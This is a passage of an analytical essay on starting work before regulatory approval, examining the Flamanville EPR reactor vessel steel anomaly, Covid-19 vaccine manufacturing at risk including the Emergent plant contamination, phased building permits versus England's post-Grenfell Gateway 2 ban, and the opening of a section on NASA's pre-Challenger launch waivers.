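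It is less clear what Areva already knew about the steel. Laurent Thieffry, EDF's project director, told the hearing that the test results arrived in the last quarter of 2014. But Denis Baupin, a member of parliament, cited two Areva notes from 2010 that recorded close to 0.3% carbon in metal shavings from the head, well above the limit. He argued that Areva therefore had information about the problem before EDF installed the vessel and asked whether it had alerted ASN. When another member asked whether Areva had seen the problem in 2010, the company's representative did not answer directly. If Areva told nobody, EDF accepted a risk without information its supplier had.

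According to OPECST (2019), the French parliament's technology assessment office, ASN had carried out 33 inspections of the vessel's construction by 2016, and the private inspection body it had appointed had carried out 2,811. But nobody had measured the strength of the steel at the center of the domes before the new tests.

### What excess carbon does to the steel

Carbon collects in the part of a large ingot that cools last, and a forge has to remove most of that part. Creusot Forge used a bigger ingot than for earlier French reactors because the new head was larger and thicker, but it didn't remove enough of the carbon-rich part. *Note relative à l’examen de l’aptitude au service* (2017), by IRSN, then ASN's technical adviser, reports a carbon content of up to 0.32% in places, against an expected maximum of 0.22%. Reheating the finished steel would not have helped, because the carbon-rich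 area was too large for the carbon to even out.

Too much carbon lowers the steel's toughness, its resistance to a spreading crack. The danger is greatest when cold water suddenly cools the hot metal, for example after a pipe breaks. A small crack in the head or bottom could then spread and burst the vessel, and the plant might not be able to cool its fuel.

The reactor's safety case assumes that the vessel will never break, so the plant has no systems to deal with a rupture. This made the low impact test results alarming. The requirement was 60 joules, but Pierre-Franck Chevet, ASN's chairman, recalled at the hearing that the lowest result was 36 and the average 52. An IRSN specialist gave an average of 46.

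### What the test programme measured

An impact test is a quick check of quality, but engineers need a direct measurement of the steel's toughness to calculate whether a crack will spread. That measurement destroys the sample, so Areva cut up similar domes it had forged for other reactors and had to show that they were representative of the ones at Flamanville.

Areva wanted to find out whether a crack that inspectors had missed could start to grow in the weakest steel under the worst conditions. ASN's *Anomalie de la cuve du réacteur EPR de Flamanville* (2017) describes the three parts of its analysis. Areva detected no cracks but assumed that one of the smallest detectable size was present. It measured the toughness of the carbon-rich steel. It also listed the loads the head and bottom could face in normal operation and in accidents, mainly sudden temperature changes.

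Areva combined the results into a margin factor, which is the steel's toughness divided by the product of the stress on the crack and a safety coefficient. For example, if the stress is 50 units and the safety coefficient is 2, the steel needs a toughness of 100. Steel with a toughness of 150 then has a margin factor of 1.5. If extra carbon reduces its toughness to 120, the factor drops to 1.2, which is still above the required minimum of 1 but leaves less room for error. At Flamanville all the factors were above 1, although the carbon had reduced them appreciably.

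ASN made sure that laboratories outside Areva did most of the tests, and IRSN ran its own calculations, which did not contradict Areva's. This independence mattered because Areva had also found serious problems with the forge's records. *La sûreté des équipements sous pression nucléaires* (Le Déaut and Sido, 2017) records a hearing at which Bernard Fontana, head of Areva's reactor business, said that staff had omitted or altered some test values over several decades. ASN had Areva repeat some of the original tests on the vessel parts, and the new results were satisfactory.

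### Acceptance with conditions

ASN gave its decision on October 10, 2017, in *Avis n° 2017-AV-0298*. It found that the vessel did not meet the requirement for technical qualification, which is meant to show that the manufacturer has controlled such variations in the steel. Areva had misjudged a known risk that it could have avoided with existing techniques. But ASN concluded that the steel was tough enough to prevent a sudden rupture, with the required safety factors.

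The rules allowed Areva to ask for authorization anyway, and ASN granted it on October 9, 2018, based on other evidence that the vessel EDF had already installed was safe. This in effect waived a safety requirement that the vessel had failed. At Vogtle, by contrast, a part installed early still had to meet the standard.

ASN requires EDF to inspect the bottom of the vessel at every full requalification of the reactor's main cooling circuit, looking for cracks within 20 millimeters of the inner and outer surfaces. Nobody had shown that similar inspections were possible on the head, which has many openings for control rods and instruments, so ASN barred EDF from using the head after December 31, 2024.

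The 2024 date came from the manufacturing schedule. ASN's technical note of June 2017 says that a new head would take about seven years to make and could be ready by the end of 2024, so the old one could not be used after that. The October opinion adds that no known mechanism would create a defect or make one grow quickly while the reactor ran. This safety reason supports allowing limited use of the head, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 2024 rather than 2022 or 2026.

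### How the deadline moved

In its *Demande de modification de l'autorisation relative à la mise en service* (December 22, 2022), Framatome asked ASN to change the authorization. ASN then allowed EDF to keep the head until the end of the reactor's first operating cycle, Nuclear Engineering International reported. By then the project was far behind schedule, and the reactor did not achieve its first chain reaction until September 3, 2024. Under the old deadline, EDF would have had to stop using the head less than four months later.

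The new head was also late. *ASN allows longer use of Flamanville EPR vessel head* (World Nuclear News) gave October 2024 as the delivery date, but EDF did not announce its arrival until June 16, 2026, according to *The shocking story of the Flamanville 3 lid* (Laponche and Labrousse, 2026). The reactor was due to stop on September 26 for a 350-day inspection that includes replacing the head, according to *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (Boursorama). *350 jours d’arrêt et déjà un incident* (2026) reported that the shutdown was under way by October 1.

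EDF therefore used the old head for almost 21 months past the original deadline, but for only about two years in total. When ASN chose the 2024 date, it expected the reactor to start at the end of 2018, which would have allowed about six years of operation with the old head. ASN could have avoided the problem by limiting the head's operating time instead of setting a calendar date.

### Did ASN tell EDF that it was building at its own risk?

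EDF installed the vessel in January 2014 knowing that tests were outstanding. It chose to keep building after ASN announced the anomaly on April 7, 2015, even though it now knew that similar steel had failed those tests. By that June the steam generators were in place and welders were finishing the pipes that connect them to the vessel, and each month of work made the vessel harder to remove.

The clearest known statement about who was responsible came from Jacques Repussard, the head of IRSN, which advises ASN. He told the 2015 hearing that EDF had chosen not to interrupt construction during the tests and added, "C'est son choix d'exploitant" ("that is its choice as operator"). The statement attributes the decision to EDF but leaves open who would pay if ASN rejected the vessel, and Repussard was not speaking for ASN.

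ASN's technical note of June 2017 and its October opinion contain no warning that EDF was continuing at its own risk. Both came more than three years after the installation, so any warning is more likely to be in ASN's earlier letters to the companies. It is unclear whether ASN ever gave one.

The safety authority, ASN, knew about the work. Areva's *Flamanville EPR vessel brought into the reactor building* (2014) says that ASN oversaw the installation. In *EPR reactor information letter n 17*, ASN judged the assembly of the main cooling circuit up to April 2015 satisfactory and also reported the problem with the steel.

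Thieffry promised that EDF would comply with ASN's decisions, which presumably included removing the vessel if necessary. But EDF is not known to have given a written commitment like the one Southern Nuclear gave at Vogtle to restore the approved design. Thieffry also told the hearing that EDF moved to the next step only when the results of the previous one were positive. That is hard to reconcile with installing a vessel whose tests were unfinished.

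Some members of parliament raised the financial risk early. Senator Bruno Sido wanted work to stop until the results were in, partly so that EDF would not waste money on construction it might have to undo. Baupin asked who would pay if EDF had to remove the vessel, and he expected that electricity customers would. If he was right, EDF could not accept the whole financial risk by itself.

### Did the installed vessel sway the decision?

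Because EDF had installed the Flamanville vessel early, removing it would have been very expensive, which added to the sunk-cost pressure. Rejecting the vessel would have added delays and billions of euros to a project that already cost €10.5 billion, according to Enerdata's *Flamanville EPR vessel will be fit for service until 2024*. Critics argue that no regulator could ignore a cost of that size, and that ASN relaxed a requirement it would otherwise have enforced. Laponche (2018), a critic of the project, called ASN's draft authorization unacceptable and wanted it annulled.

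The different treatment of the two parts fits this reading. ASN let EDF keep the bottom but ordered it to replace the head, the only one of the two that EDF could replace without removing the vessel. Repussard had said in 2015 that an unfit head would cost some money, but an unfit bottom would condemn the whole vessel. The 2024 deadline also suggests that practical matters influenced the conditions, even if they didn't affect the decision to accept the vessel.

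In its opinion, ASN gave only technical reasons for accepting the vessel and didn't mention cost. It treated the bottom and the head differently because EDF could inspect the bottom but not the head. The bottom also has no openings to weaken it, and Areva had removed more of its carbon-rich metal because the bottom was thinner.

In reaching its conclusion, ASN relied on the opinion of a group of experts that it had appointed itself, according to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022*. ASN had also shown that it would stop expensive work. It told EDF to suspend concrete pouring at Flamanville in 2008 and 2011, as ASN recalled in its report on 2023. Chevet told an Assemblée nationale inquiry that ASN had shut down twelve operating reactors to check for similar carbon problems. ASN also insisted on a new head although EDF hoped to prove that it could keep the old one, according to World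 Nuclear News' *EDF 'aims to prove' Flamanville 3 reactor cap can stay*.

These examples show that ASN was willing to impose large costs, but none was as drastic as rejecting the vessel would have been. After a pause in concreting or a reactor inspection, EDF could carry on with what it had already built, whereas rejecting the vessel might have ended the project.

The technical case for accepting the vessel is good, and there is no direct evidence that cost changed ASN's conclusion. But ASN had to judge how much margin was enough, and Chevet said at the 2015 hearing that this would involve some discretion. Pressure is most likely to affect that kind of judgment, and it may not show in the calculations. The opinion cites nothing like the US rule that bars officials from considering money spent on early foundations, though even that rule could not have shown what ASN's five commissioners were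 thinking.

The record also cannot show what ASN would have decided if the vessel had still been in Areva's workshop. It might have accepted the same steel on the same evidence, or it might have told Areva to forge the bottom again using one of the techniques that ASN said were available.

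## Covid-19 vaccines made before authorization

A rejected vaccine is much easier to get rid of than a reactor vessel, because the manufacturer can destroy its stock without dismantling anything. In 2020 the US government took advantage of this by paying companies to make Covid-19 vaccines on a huge scale while they were still testing whether the vaccines worked.

Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), backed six vaccine candidates, knowing that some might fail. Doses of a failed vaccine would be wasted, but doses of a successful one would be ready when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, authorized it.

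### Which steps overlapped

Companies usually develop a vaccine one step at a time, testing it in cells and animals, then in people. A phase 1 trial usually has fewer than 100 healthy volunteers, phase 2 has up to several hundred, and phase 3 can have thousands. The FDA reviews the results, and the company then makes the vaccine in bulk.

Companies usually develop vaccines one phase at a time, partly to save money. Two vaccine companies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that each phase is costly and helps them judge whether the next is likely to succeed. A company that makes millions of doses before the phase 3 results gives up that financial protection, but people outside the trials still can't receive the vaccine until FDA authorizes it.

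The companies didn't need a waiver to make vaccines before authorization. In the United States a company needs FDA's permission to market a vaccine, but it can build up stock beforehand. Companies normally do some manufacturing during development, because FDA reviews the production process as well as the vaccine. By January 2021 five of the six companies had started commercial-scale manufacturing, although only two had authorization, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

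The contracts encouraged companies to overlap development and manufacturing. HHS's contract with Moderna, *Development of an mRNA Vaccine for SARS-CoV-2*, put the later trials and the expansion of manufacturing into a single project. Its contract with Sanofi also combined development with large-scale manufacturing.

Companies overlapped the trials too. All five that had begun phase 3 by January 2021 did so before completing phase 1. One company said it normally spent six months reviewing phase 2 data before moving on, but this time it took three weeks. All six companies still collected early safety and antibody results from a small number of people before starting large trials.

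Overlapping the tests differs from manufacturing early because volunteers bear some of the risk. At least half of the companies began phase 1 before finishing certain animal studies. They relied on data from other vaccines that used the same technology, or ran the animal studies alongside the human trials. One company had more than ten earlier toxicology studies of its technology, none of which had raised safety concerns. Those studies were good evidence, but they hadn't tested the new vaccine, and accepting financial losses doesn't replace a missing animal study. FDA review protected the volunteers, since the agency had 30 days to object before a company could start testing in people.

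### How much time it saved

The FDA authorized the first two vaccines less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. No earlier vaccine had reached Americans so quickly. Vaccinations began on December 14, 2020, three days after the FDA authorized the vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. Pfizer could supply doses that soon because they had been made before authorization.

The time saved by early manufacturing is hard to separate from the time saved by faster trials, but the contract dates allow a rough estimate. The U.S. Army Contracting Command (2020) signed a production contract with Moderna on August 11, and FDA authorized the vaccine on December 18. Moderna therefore had about four months to produce doses under that contract before anyone outside a trial could receive one. If it had waited for authorization, it would have had to do that work afterward, while people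 were dying for lack of a vaccine.

Even with the early start, there was not enough vaccine at first. By the end of January, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what Pfizer and Moderna had promised to deliver by the end of March.

Two GAO reports show that reported Covid-19 deaths in the United States rose from about 449,000 in early February 2021 to more than 545,000 by March 27, an increase of roughly 96,000 in 50 days. When waiting means that many more deaths, a government can reasonably waste a great deal of money to avoid the delay. Most companies that want to start early would lose only money or market share by waiting, so they have a much weaker case.

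### Who stood to lose the money

Between March and November 2020, the government awarded an estimated $12.8 billion to develop vaccines and buy the first 600 million doses, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). It negotiated different terms with each company, so the financial risk fell on different parties.

Pfizer kept most of the financial risk of making its vaccine early. The government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only as Pfizer delivered them after FDA authorization. If Pfizer had abandoned the vaccine because of safety or efficacy data, the government could have ended the agreement at no cost. In a press release by Pfizer (2020), chief executive Albert Bourla said the company had decided early to begin large-scale manufacturing "at our own risk". The order still helped Pfizer by guaranteeing a buyer if the vaccine succeeded.

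Moderna had much more government support. It received $430 million for trials and other development, then a $1.2 billion contract for 100 million doses. The government paid in installments as Moderna reached milestones, and authorization was not a condition of payment. If the vaccine had failed, the government could have ended the contract, but it might already have paid for a lot of useless vaccine.

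The Moderna contract also offered a bonus of $3 per dose, or $300 million on 100 million doses, if the FDA authorized the vaccine by January 31, 2021. The bonus gave Moderna a strong reason to apply quickly, which made it more important that someone other than Moderna decided whether the evidence was good enough.

AstraZeneca's first US production agreement was also worth $1.2 billion for 100 million doses, again with milestone payments that did not depend on authorization. The government could have withdrawn if FDA had put the trials on hold for long enough, but it would have owed the company for the completed share of the work and for reasonable costs of stopping. Many other countries used the vaccine, but it never received US authorization, so the government could give the vaccine it had helped pay for to other countries but could not offer it to Americans.

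Sanofi had an even larger production award, $1.8 billion, on similar payment terms. By late March 2021 it had not started phase 3 trials, while three of its competitors had authorization. The government had hoped to protect itself by spreading its money over several vaccines and three technologies. This made it less likely that the whole program would fail, but more likely that some of the money would be wasted.

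A few contract terms limited the loss. Moderna could not claim extra money for work it continued after the government ordered it to stop. An early agreement with Novavax, published by HHS, capped the company's spending at $21,952,384 until the two sides settled the final contract, which could not exceed $60 million. The spending cap was not tied to FDA review, but a company could use a similar cap for work awaiting safety approval.

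The five companies that took public development funding let federal officials into their factories in return, to monitor production. Pfizer took no development funding, and its agreement gave officials no such right. Trading funding for access was sensible, because a company has less reason to be careful with someone else's money.

### What the government never waived

Companies still needed trial evidence, regardless of how much money they risked. The FDA announced that it would require at least one well-designed phase 3 trial clearly showing that a vaccine was safe and effective. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were each about 95% effective in their trials.

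FDA accepted a shorter follow-up than it would for a full license. A license application typically includes at least six months of safety data after the last injection, but half of the participants in these trials had been followed for two months or less. FDA's reason was that most adverse events appear within about six weeks. Under the emergency law, it also had to find that the known and potential benefits outweighed the known and potential risks. This was a decision about safety, so the doses already manufactured were not a reason to authorize a vaccine.

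Some safety risk remained after authorization. By January 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recorded 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. The trials could easily have missed reactions that rare, especially since they had excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines. In April the CDC and FDA recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six reported cases of an unusual blood clot.

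FDA was also in an awkward position because it is part of HHS, one of the two departments paying for the vaccines, and refusing to authorize them would have forced HHS to write off the doses. The trial results were excellent, so FDA did not face a hard choice, and nobody knows how well it would have resisted sunk-cost pressure to authorize a mediocre vaccine with 100 million doses in storage.

Even after FDA authorized a vaccine, each batch still had to pass quality checks before release. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was sound, but manufacturing problems at a Baltimore factory made some of it unusable.

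### The Emergent plant in Baltimore

Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer, made the active ingredient of both the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines at its Bayview plant. In May 2020 the government awarded it $628 million to support this work. A month earlier, government inspectors had reported that the plant had poorly trained staff and inadequate protection against contamination.

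Most of what is known about the plant comes from a congressional staff report, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). The staff wrote it for two Democratic committee chairs, and it is more favorable to the Biden administration than to the Trump administration. But it relies heavily on internal emails and on information from the vaccine companies, so its account of the plant itself is probably sound.

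Emergent began making AstraZeneca's vaccine in late July 2020, before it had fixed all the problems. In November an outside consultant warned Emergent that work at the plant did not comply with manufacturing standards. Three days later, senior Johnson & Johnson executives agreed to go ahead with production there, although their compliance director had raised concerns about Emergent's limited experience.

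Making Johnson & Johnson's vaccine at Bayview carried two separate risks, that the vaccine would fail its trials and that the factory would fail to make it properly. The vaccine passed its trials, and the FDA authorized it in February 2021, but waiting for that result would not have reduced the risk of contamination at the factory.

Microbes spoiled seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine in October and November 2020. AstraZeneca sent its own specialists, who found that poor cleaning was part of the cause. In December, contamination and equipment failure ruined roughly 30 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. In March 2021, a Johnson & Johnson batch failed a test, and further testing showed that AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated it.

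The congressional report put the total at nearly 400 million doses destroyed or due for destruction. About 240 million of these were made in late 2020 and early 2021. Another 60 million AstraZeneca doses expired in quarantine, and Emergent lost 90 million more after it resumed production. In August the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) added 135 million, bringing the total to more than 525 million.

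These numbers include batches that workers abandoned partway through, so many of the "doses" never reached a vial. Bruggeman and Pezenik (2022), in *Emergent BioSolutions discarded ingredients for 400 million COVID-19 vaccines, probe finds*, described the earlier total more precisely as up to 400 million doses' worth of the key component, more than five times what Emergent had disclosed.

### How the faulty stock stayed out of use

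Johnson & Johnson found the cross-contamination by testing the product. FDA inspectors had visited Emergent's plant in September 2020 and February 2021 and found both times that it fell short of the required standards, but production continued. Peter Marks, who led FDA's vaccine center, later said "Shame on us" and admitted that the agency had relied too much on Emergent's experience.

About an hour before inspectors toured the plant in February, Emergent employees removed bright yellow tags from two containers with a possible quality problem. They put the tags back that evening. An outside consultant concluded that they did this to avoid drawing attention to the containers.

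Emergent BioSolutions said the failed test led to the April 2021 inspection. This time FDA published its findings and said it had never authorized the plant to supply the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. No vaccine made there had been distributed for use in the United States. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that existing stock would be tested further and that FDA would release none until it was confident of the quality. FDA eventually cleared about 180 million doses.

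The public was safe mainly because no dose could be released without permission. Inspectors could be lenient, or miss two untagged containers, without the stock being released. This safeguard depends on tests that can detect the fault and on a company that reports the results.

### More than a financial loss

Taxpayers paid for much of the failure. Emergent had received $330 million under the federal contract by the time HHS terminated it in November 2021. HHS did not ask for the money back because some of the doses were usable. AstraZeneca paid Emergent more than $21 million for 18 batches it could not use, and Johnson & Johnson spent more than $11 million dealing with the cross-contamination.

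But the lost doses also used up scarce factory time and materials. Most vaccine factories were already busy before the pandemic, so the companies had to build new capacity or take it from other products. GAO found a shortage of facilities that could put vaccine into vials. One manufacturer waited up to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. The government had also given the vaccine companies priority with suppliers, so other customers had to wait.

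In April 2021, a Johnson & Johnson executive told Emergent that FDA was worried about Johnson & Johnson "continuing even at risk" to fill vials with Emergent's ingredient. If the ingredient turned out to be bad, Johnson & Johnson would lose its money, along with vials and filling-line time that someone else could have used.

Representative James Clyburn, who chaired the subcommittee, said that Emergent's failures had hampered vaccination in parts of the world where vaccine was still scarce. That is plausible, though he did not estimate how many people went without vaccine. The losses of early 2021 probably did the most damage, because vaccine was scarce then. By February 2022, Johnson & Johnson was reviewing how much demand remained for its vaccine.

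Early manufacturing was still justified, because without it people would have waited months longer for the vaccines that worked. But faulty doses can cause more than financial losses. Even if they never leave the factory, making them ties up scarce equipment and materials, and the resulting shortage can harm patients who go without a vaccine. An exposure cap for such work should therefore limit the scarce equipment and materials committed, as well as the money.

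The decision to use Emergent's Bayview plant before it was ready is much harder to defend. About a third of the commercial AstraZeneca batches made there between July 2020 and April 2021 failed. The FDA let Emergent restart production in July 2021 with five concerns unresolved, and over the next seven months the plant made 15 more batches, equal to about 225 million doses, all of which were lost.

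## Building permits at the holder's own risk, and England's ban on early starts

In much of the United States, a builder can pour the foundations before the building department has approved the rest of the design, but bears the loss if the department later refuses approval. In England, starting work on a high-rise apartment building before the regulator has approved it is a crime.

### Foundations first in American codes

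The International Building Code is a model code that American states and cities adopt, often with changes. Section 107.3.3 of the 2021 edition lets a building official issue a permit for part of a building before approving plans for the whole building, according to the Houston Permitting Center's *Phased Construction Permitting Options* (2025).

Snohomish County's *Building Code* (2014), in Washington State, contains the same kind of rule. The building official may issue a permit for foundations, or any other part of a building, before the builder submits the full plans. The builder must first file adequate information and detailed statements that comply with the code. The permit holder then proceeds "at the holder's own risk" and "without assurance that a permit for the entire structure will be granted".

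The builder accepts only a financial risk, because the foundations still have to meet the code. Another section of the code bars the builder from continuing past any inspection point without approval. If an inspector finds a fault, Snohomish County requires the builder to correct it and to leave that part uncovered until the official approves covering it.

Some places add conditions. Sarasota, Florida, asks for a "hold harmless" letter in which the permit holder acknowledges proceeding at its own risk. This is close to a written acceptance of financial risk, though its main purpose is presumably to protect the city from lawsuits. Another local code, *Approval in Part*, requires the builder to show that waiting would cause unjustifiable hardship. That should discourage routine early starts, but almost any builder can say that delay costs money.

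If the official rejects the full design, the builder has a foundation but no right to build on it. The builder can redesign the building, alter the foundation or give up. Unlike the NRC's limited work authorization, the clause doesn't require a plan for restoring the site.

Such failures may be rare. In *SurveyResults Foundation Only* (2023), a survey of building officials, one department recalled issuing many foundation-only permits and having trouble with only one. That permit was for an addition that turned out to be larger than the code allowed, and the holders had to find a solution quickly. They knew they were building at their own risk but still blamed the department for not warning them.

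One department's recollection is weak evidence of how often early starts go wrong. But the case shows that a clause about risk does not stop people from blaming the official who let them start. An official who expects that blame may look harder for a way to approve the rest. The case also shows why a reviewer needs an outline of the whole project, since the problem was the size of the addition and the foundation may have been sound.

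### Why England banned early starts

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which had combustible cladding and insulation, killed 72 people. The public inquiry found that construction regulation was too complex and fragmented. Builders could often choose who checked their work, which gave the checkers a commercial reason to be lenient.

Dame Judith Hackitt's independent review recommended a new system for overseeing higher-risk buildings. Under the old system, developers could choose or change critical features after construction had begun. The chair of the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee described this fault in a June 2026 debate, recorded in Westminster Brief's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026).

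Suppose a contractor finds a cheaper cladding when a tower is half built. Someone has to work out how the new material would behave in a fire alongside the insulation and window frames, but workers are already on site and every week costs money, so there is pressure to rush the check. A reviewer who sees the complete design before work starts has more time and can ask for changes that require only a new drawing.

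The Building Safety Act 2022 created the Building Safety Regulator and a series of checkpoints, including Gateway 2 before construction and Gateway 3 before people move in. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness from the regulator called Gateway 2 a "hard stop". Gateway 2 applies to buildings that are at least seven stories or 18 meters high and contain two or more homes, a hospital or a care home.

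*The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023*, in force since October 2023, ban anyone from starting work until the client, meaning whoever commissions the building, has received the regulator's approval and met any requirements attached to the start. The client has to submit plans showing that the building would comply with the building regulations, and explain how it will control the construction, manage changes and report dangerous problems. The regulator consults the fire authority before deciding. If the client later wants a major change, work on that part has to stop until the regulator approves it.

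A developer cannot get around the ban by offering to bear the loss or by arguing that waiting is expensive. Apart from minor or self-certified work, the main exception is for emergency repairs, when waiting would be dangerous. According to the government's guidance, *Building control approval for higher-risk buildings*, an owner can begin an urgent repair immediately but must notify the regulator by the end of the first working day after the work starts. The owner may not use the exception to fix problems caused by its own poor planning.

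Gateway 3 alone could in theory protect residents, because they don't move in until the tower is finished. But a regulator that found a serious design fault at that stage might have to order the developer to strip the walls or add a staircase. It would be under the same kind of pressure that critics believe ASN felt at Flamanville.

### What the wait has cost

The regulations give the regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building and 8 weeks for work on an existing one, unless the applicant agrees in writing to a longer period. According to RIBA, the British architects' institute, approval took an average of 36 weeks over the first 18 months, to March 2025. Housing Today (2026) reported that by August 2025 the median for new buildings was 43 weeks and the regulator was approving 39% of applications.

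Estimates of the number of homes held up vary widely. Hackitt told a Lords committee in July 2025 that it was about 30,000, according to Propertymark's *Building Safety Regulator told to tackle delays* (2025). That autumn the British Property Federation, which represents property companies, said 61,000 homes were awaiting a decision, according to Inside Housing's *BSR approves more than 11,000 new homes but misses forecasts*. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data November 2025 to January 2026* (2026) reports 37,065 homes in live applications for new buildings in January 2026. These counts may cover different kinds of application, and they overstate how many homes were late because they include applications still within the 12-week limit.

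Industry groups made broader claims, which members of Parliament repeated. The federation said delays were holding back two thirds of planned build-to-rent homes, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd October 2025* (2025). In a December debate, also recorded on Parallel Parliament, a member cited the Construction Plant-hire Association's claim that more than 150 high-rise projects had stalled across the UK. Gateway 2 applies only in England, so this UK-wide figure should be treated with some caution.

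The delays also left people living in danger, because owners need approval to replace flammable cladding. One leaseholder told the Lords committee that her building had been waiting since the need for work was first identified in 2019. Tuahene (2025), in *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords*, reported that the committee heard repeated complaints of decisions taking more than nine months. The existing danger in an occupied tower remains until the work is finished, so a ban on early starts is much harder to justify for these repairs than for construction on an empty site, where waiting endangers no one.

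Both sides caused the delays. At first the regulator borrowed specialists from other organizations and had to assemble a team for each application. It also did not clearly explain what it wanted. Developers told the committee that different teams had made contradictory decisions on identical designs, according to HBD Online's *Lords call for changes to Building Safety Regulator approvals*.

But some applications were alarmingly bad. Some developers could not show how they had designed their buildings to avoid collapse. It was also common for applicants' own computer models to show smoke being pumped into the fire exits instead of out of them. These mistakes are the best argument for reviewing designs before construction, though not all of them justify delaying the foundations. A developer can correct a smoke system while the foundations are being built, but it shouldn't start building them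 if it can't explain what will keep the building standing.

### How the regulator sped up

The government announced reforms in June 2025, and in August the regulator set up an "innovation unit" to handle new buildings with its own specialists. It also began sending applications to outside experts in batches and gave applicants account managers, according to Inside Housing's *BSR triples its rate of Gateway 2 decisions*. A minister told the Commons that the regulator became a separate body under the housing ministry on January 27, 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 23rd February 2026*, 2026).

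In October 2025 the regulator had 91 older applications for new buildings and expected to decide 77 of them by the end of November. By November 24 it had decided 29.

The latest figures are much better. According to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026), the regulator approved 40 of the 42 applications it decided for new buildings and conversions in the 12 weeks to November 1, 2026. The median approval time was 20 weeks, less than half the 2025 peak but still eight weeks over the limit. The median was 32 weeks for replacing dangerous cladding and similar work. Live applications for new buildings and conversions covered 39,843 homes, partly because developers had rushed to apply before a new levy took effect on October 1.

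The approval rate may have risen because developers now submit better designs, because the regulator explains itself better, or because it has become more lenient. The figures count decisions but don't measure their quality. The regulator now belongs to the ministry that wants the homes built, which is a reason to watch its standards closely. No new building that went through Gateway 2 has yet reached the final assessment at Gateway 3, so the ban's effect on finished buildings is unknown.

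Factors other than approval also hold up construction. Developers had 24,689 homes under construction after passing Gateway 2, but another 24,833 homes had approval and no work on site. The regulator approved only 9,453 new homes in the latest 12-week period, so at least 15,000 of those must have been approved earlier. Permission to start early would not have helped developers who weren't ready to build.

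### Approval in stages

The Lords committee concluded that the regulator had "overcorrected" by demanding so much of the design before construction. Building Engineer's *Lords urge staged Gateway 2 approval to unlock design and build delivery* explains that this was especially awkward for design-and-build contracts, in which the contractor completes parts of the design while building. The committee wanted the regulator to say which features it had to approve first and which could follow.

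The 2023 regulations already let developers apply for one stage at a time, but the regulator accepted these applications only for complex projects, such as those with several towers. On December 18, 2025, a week after the committee's report, the Building Safety Regulator (2025) began accepting them for single towers. The first stage of a single tower must include the foundations and the ground-floor structure. According to the law firm Wedlake Bell's summary, *Staged HRB building control approvals* (2026), the change applies to towers with no more than one basement level.

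For the first stage, the developer submits full plans for the foundations and a summary of the plans and design principles for everything above them. The regulator approves only that stage, and the developer may not start the next without another approval. OpenAI used the same principle in August 2026, when it restarted its workloads one at a time.

The regulator can also approve a nearly complete design with requirements attached, if the applicant agrees in writing. For example, it can let construction start but forbid work beyond a stated point until it has approved a missing plan. Squire Patton Boggs' *Gateway 2 revisited* traces wider use of this route to industry guidance that the regulator backed in 2025. The regulator intends the route for designs that already show "substantive compliance" and lack only non-critical details.

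How much time staged approval saves depends on what the developer is waiting for. Suppose the foundations take 25 weeks to build and each review takes 20 weeks. The foundation design is ready, and the design of the tower above is either finished too or needs another 20 weeks of work. The table compares three ways of starting, the last of which would be illegal in England.

| Route | Tower can start if its design needs 20 more weeks | Tower can start if its design is finished |
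|---|---|---|
| One approval for everything | Week 65 | Week 45 |
| Separate approval for the foundations | Week 45 | Week 45 |
| Foundations started before any approval | Week 40 | Week 25 |

If the design is unfinished, staged approval saves 20 of the 25 weeks that starting without any approval would save. The regulator reviews the foundations while the architects finish the tower, then reviews the tower while the builder pours the foundations. If the design is finished, staged approval saves time only if the regulator can review the smaller application faster, because the first review still has to come before any construction.

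Under staged approval, the developer bears the same financial risk as an American builder with a phased permit. Wedlake Bell advises the parties to agree in advance who bears the risk of delays between stages. The English rules on staged applications don't include the American warning that early work is at the builder's own risk, and adding one would be useful.

The English system is better at catching problems with the whole project early, because the regulator sees at least a summary of the tower before anyone digs. The regulator also decides whether to reject a later stage based only on the application and its compliance with the rules, so the cost of the foundations is not a legitimate reason to approve a bad design.

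For most developers with unfinished designs, staged approval offers most of the benefit of an early start without a waiver. It is less useful to a developer whose finished design is waiting for review. A waiver could save that developer another 20 weeks, but only by allowing it to pour foundations that nobody has checked. Hiring more reviewers would save the same time more safely.

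## The launch waivers before the Challenger accident

NASA had a formal system for waiving safety requirements on the Space Shuttle, in which named officials signed waivers with written reasons. It used that system to keep flying booster rockets with a joint it knew could fail and kill the crew. On January 28, 1986, one of these joints failed, and Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch, killing all seven people on board.

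The NASA managers who signed the launch waivers were accepting a risk to other people's lives, whereas builders and vaccine makers who started early were mostly risking money. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, traced the waivers in its 1986 report.

### A seal without a reliable backup

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the cases, with putty to protect them from the heat. If the first ring leaked, the second was meant to hold back the gas.

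In a 1977 test, engineers found that pressure inside the motor made the joint open slightly instead of closing, which could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. Thiokol, which made the boosters, did not expect serious problems. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster program, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable".

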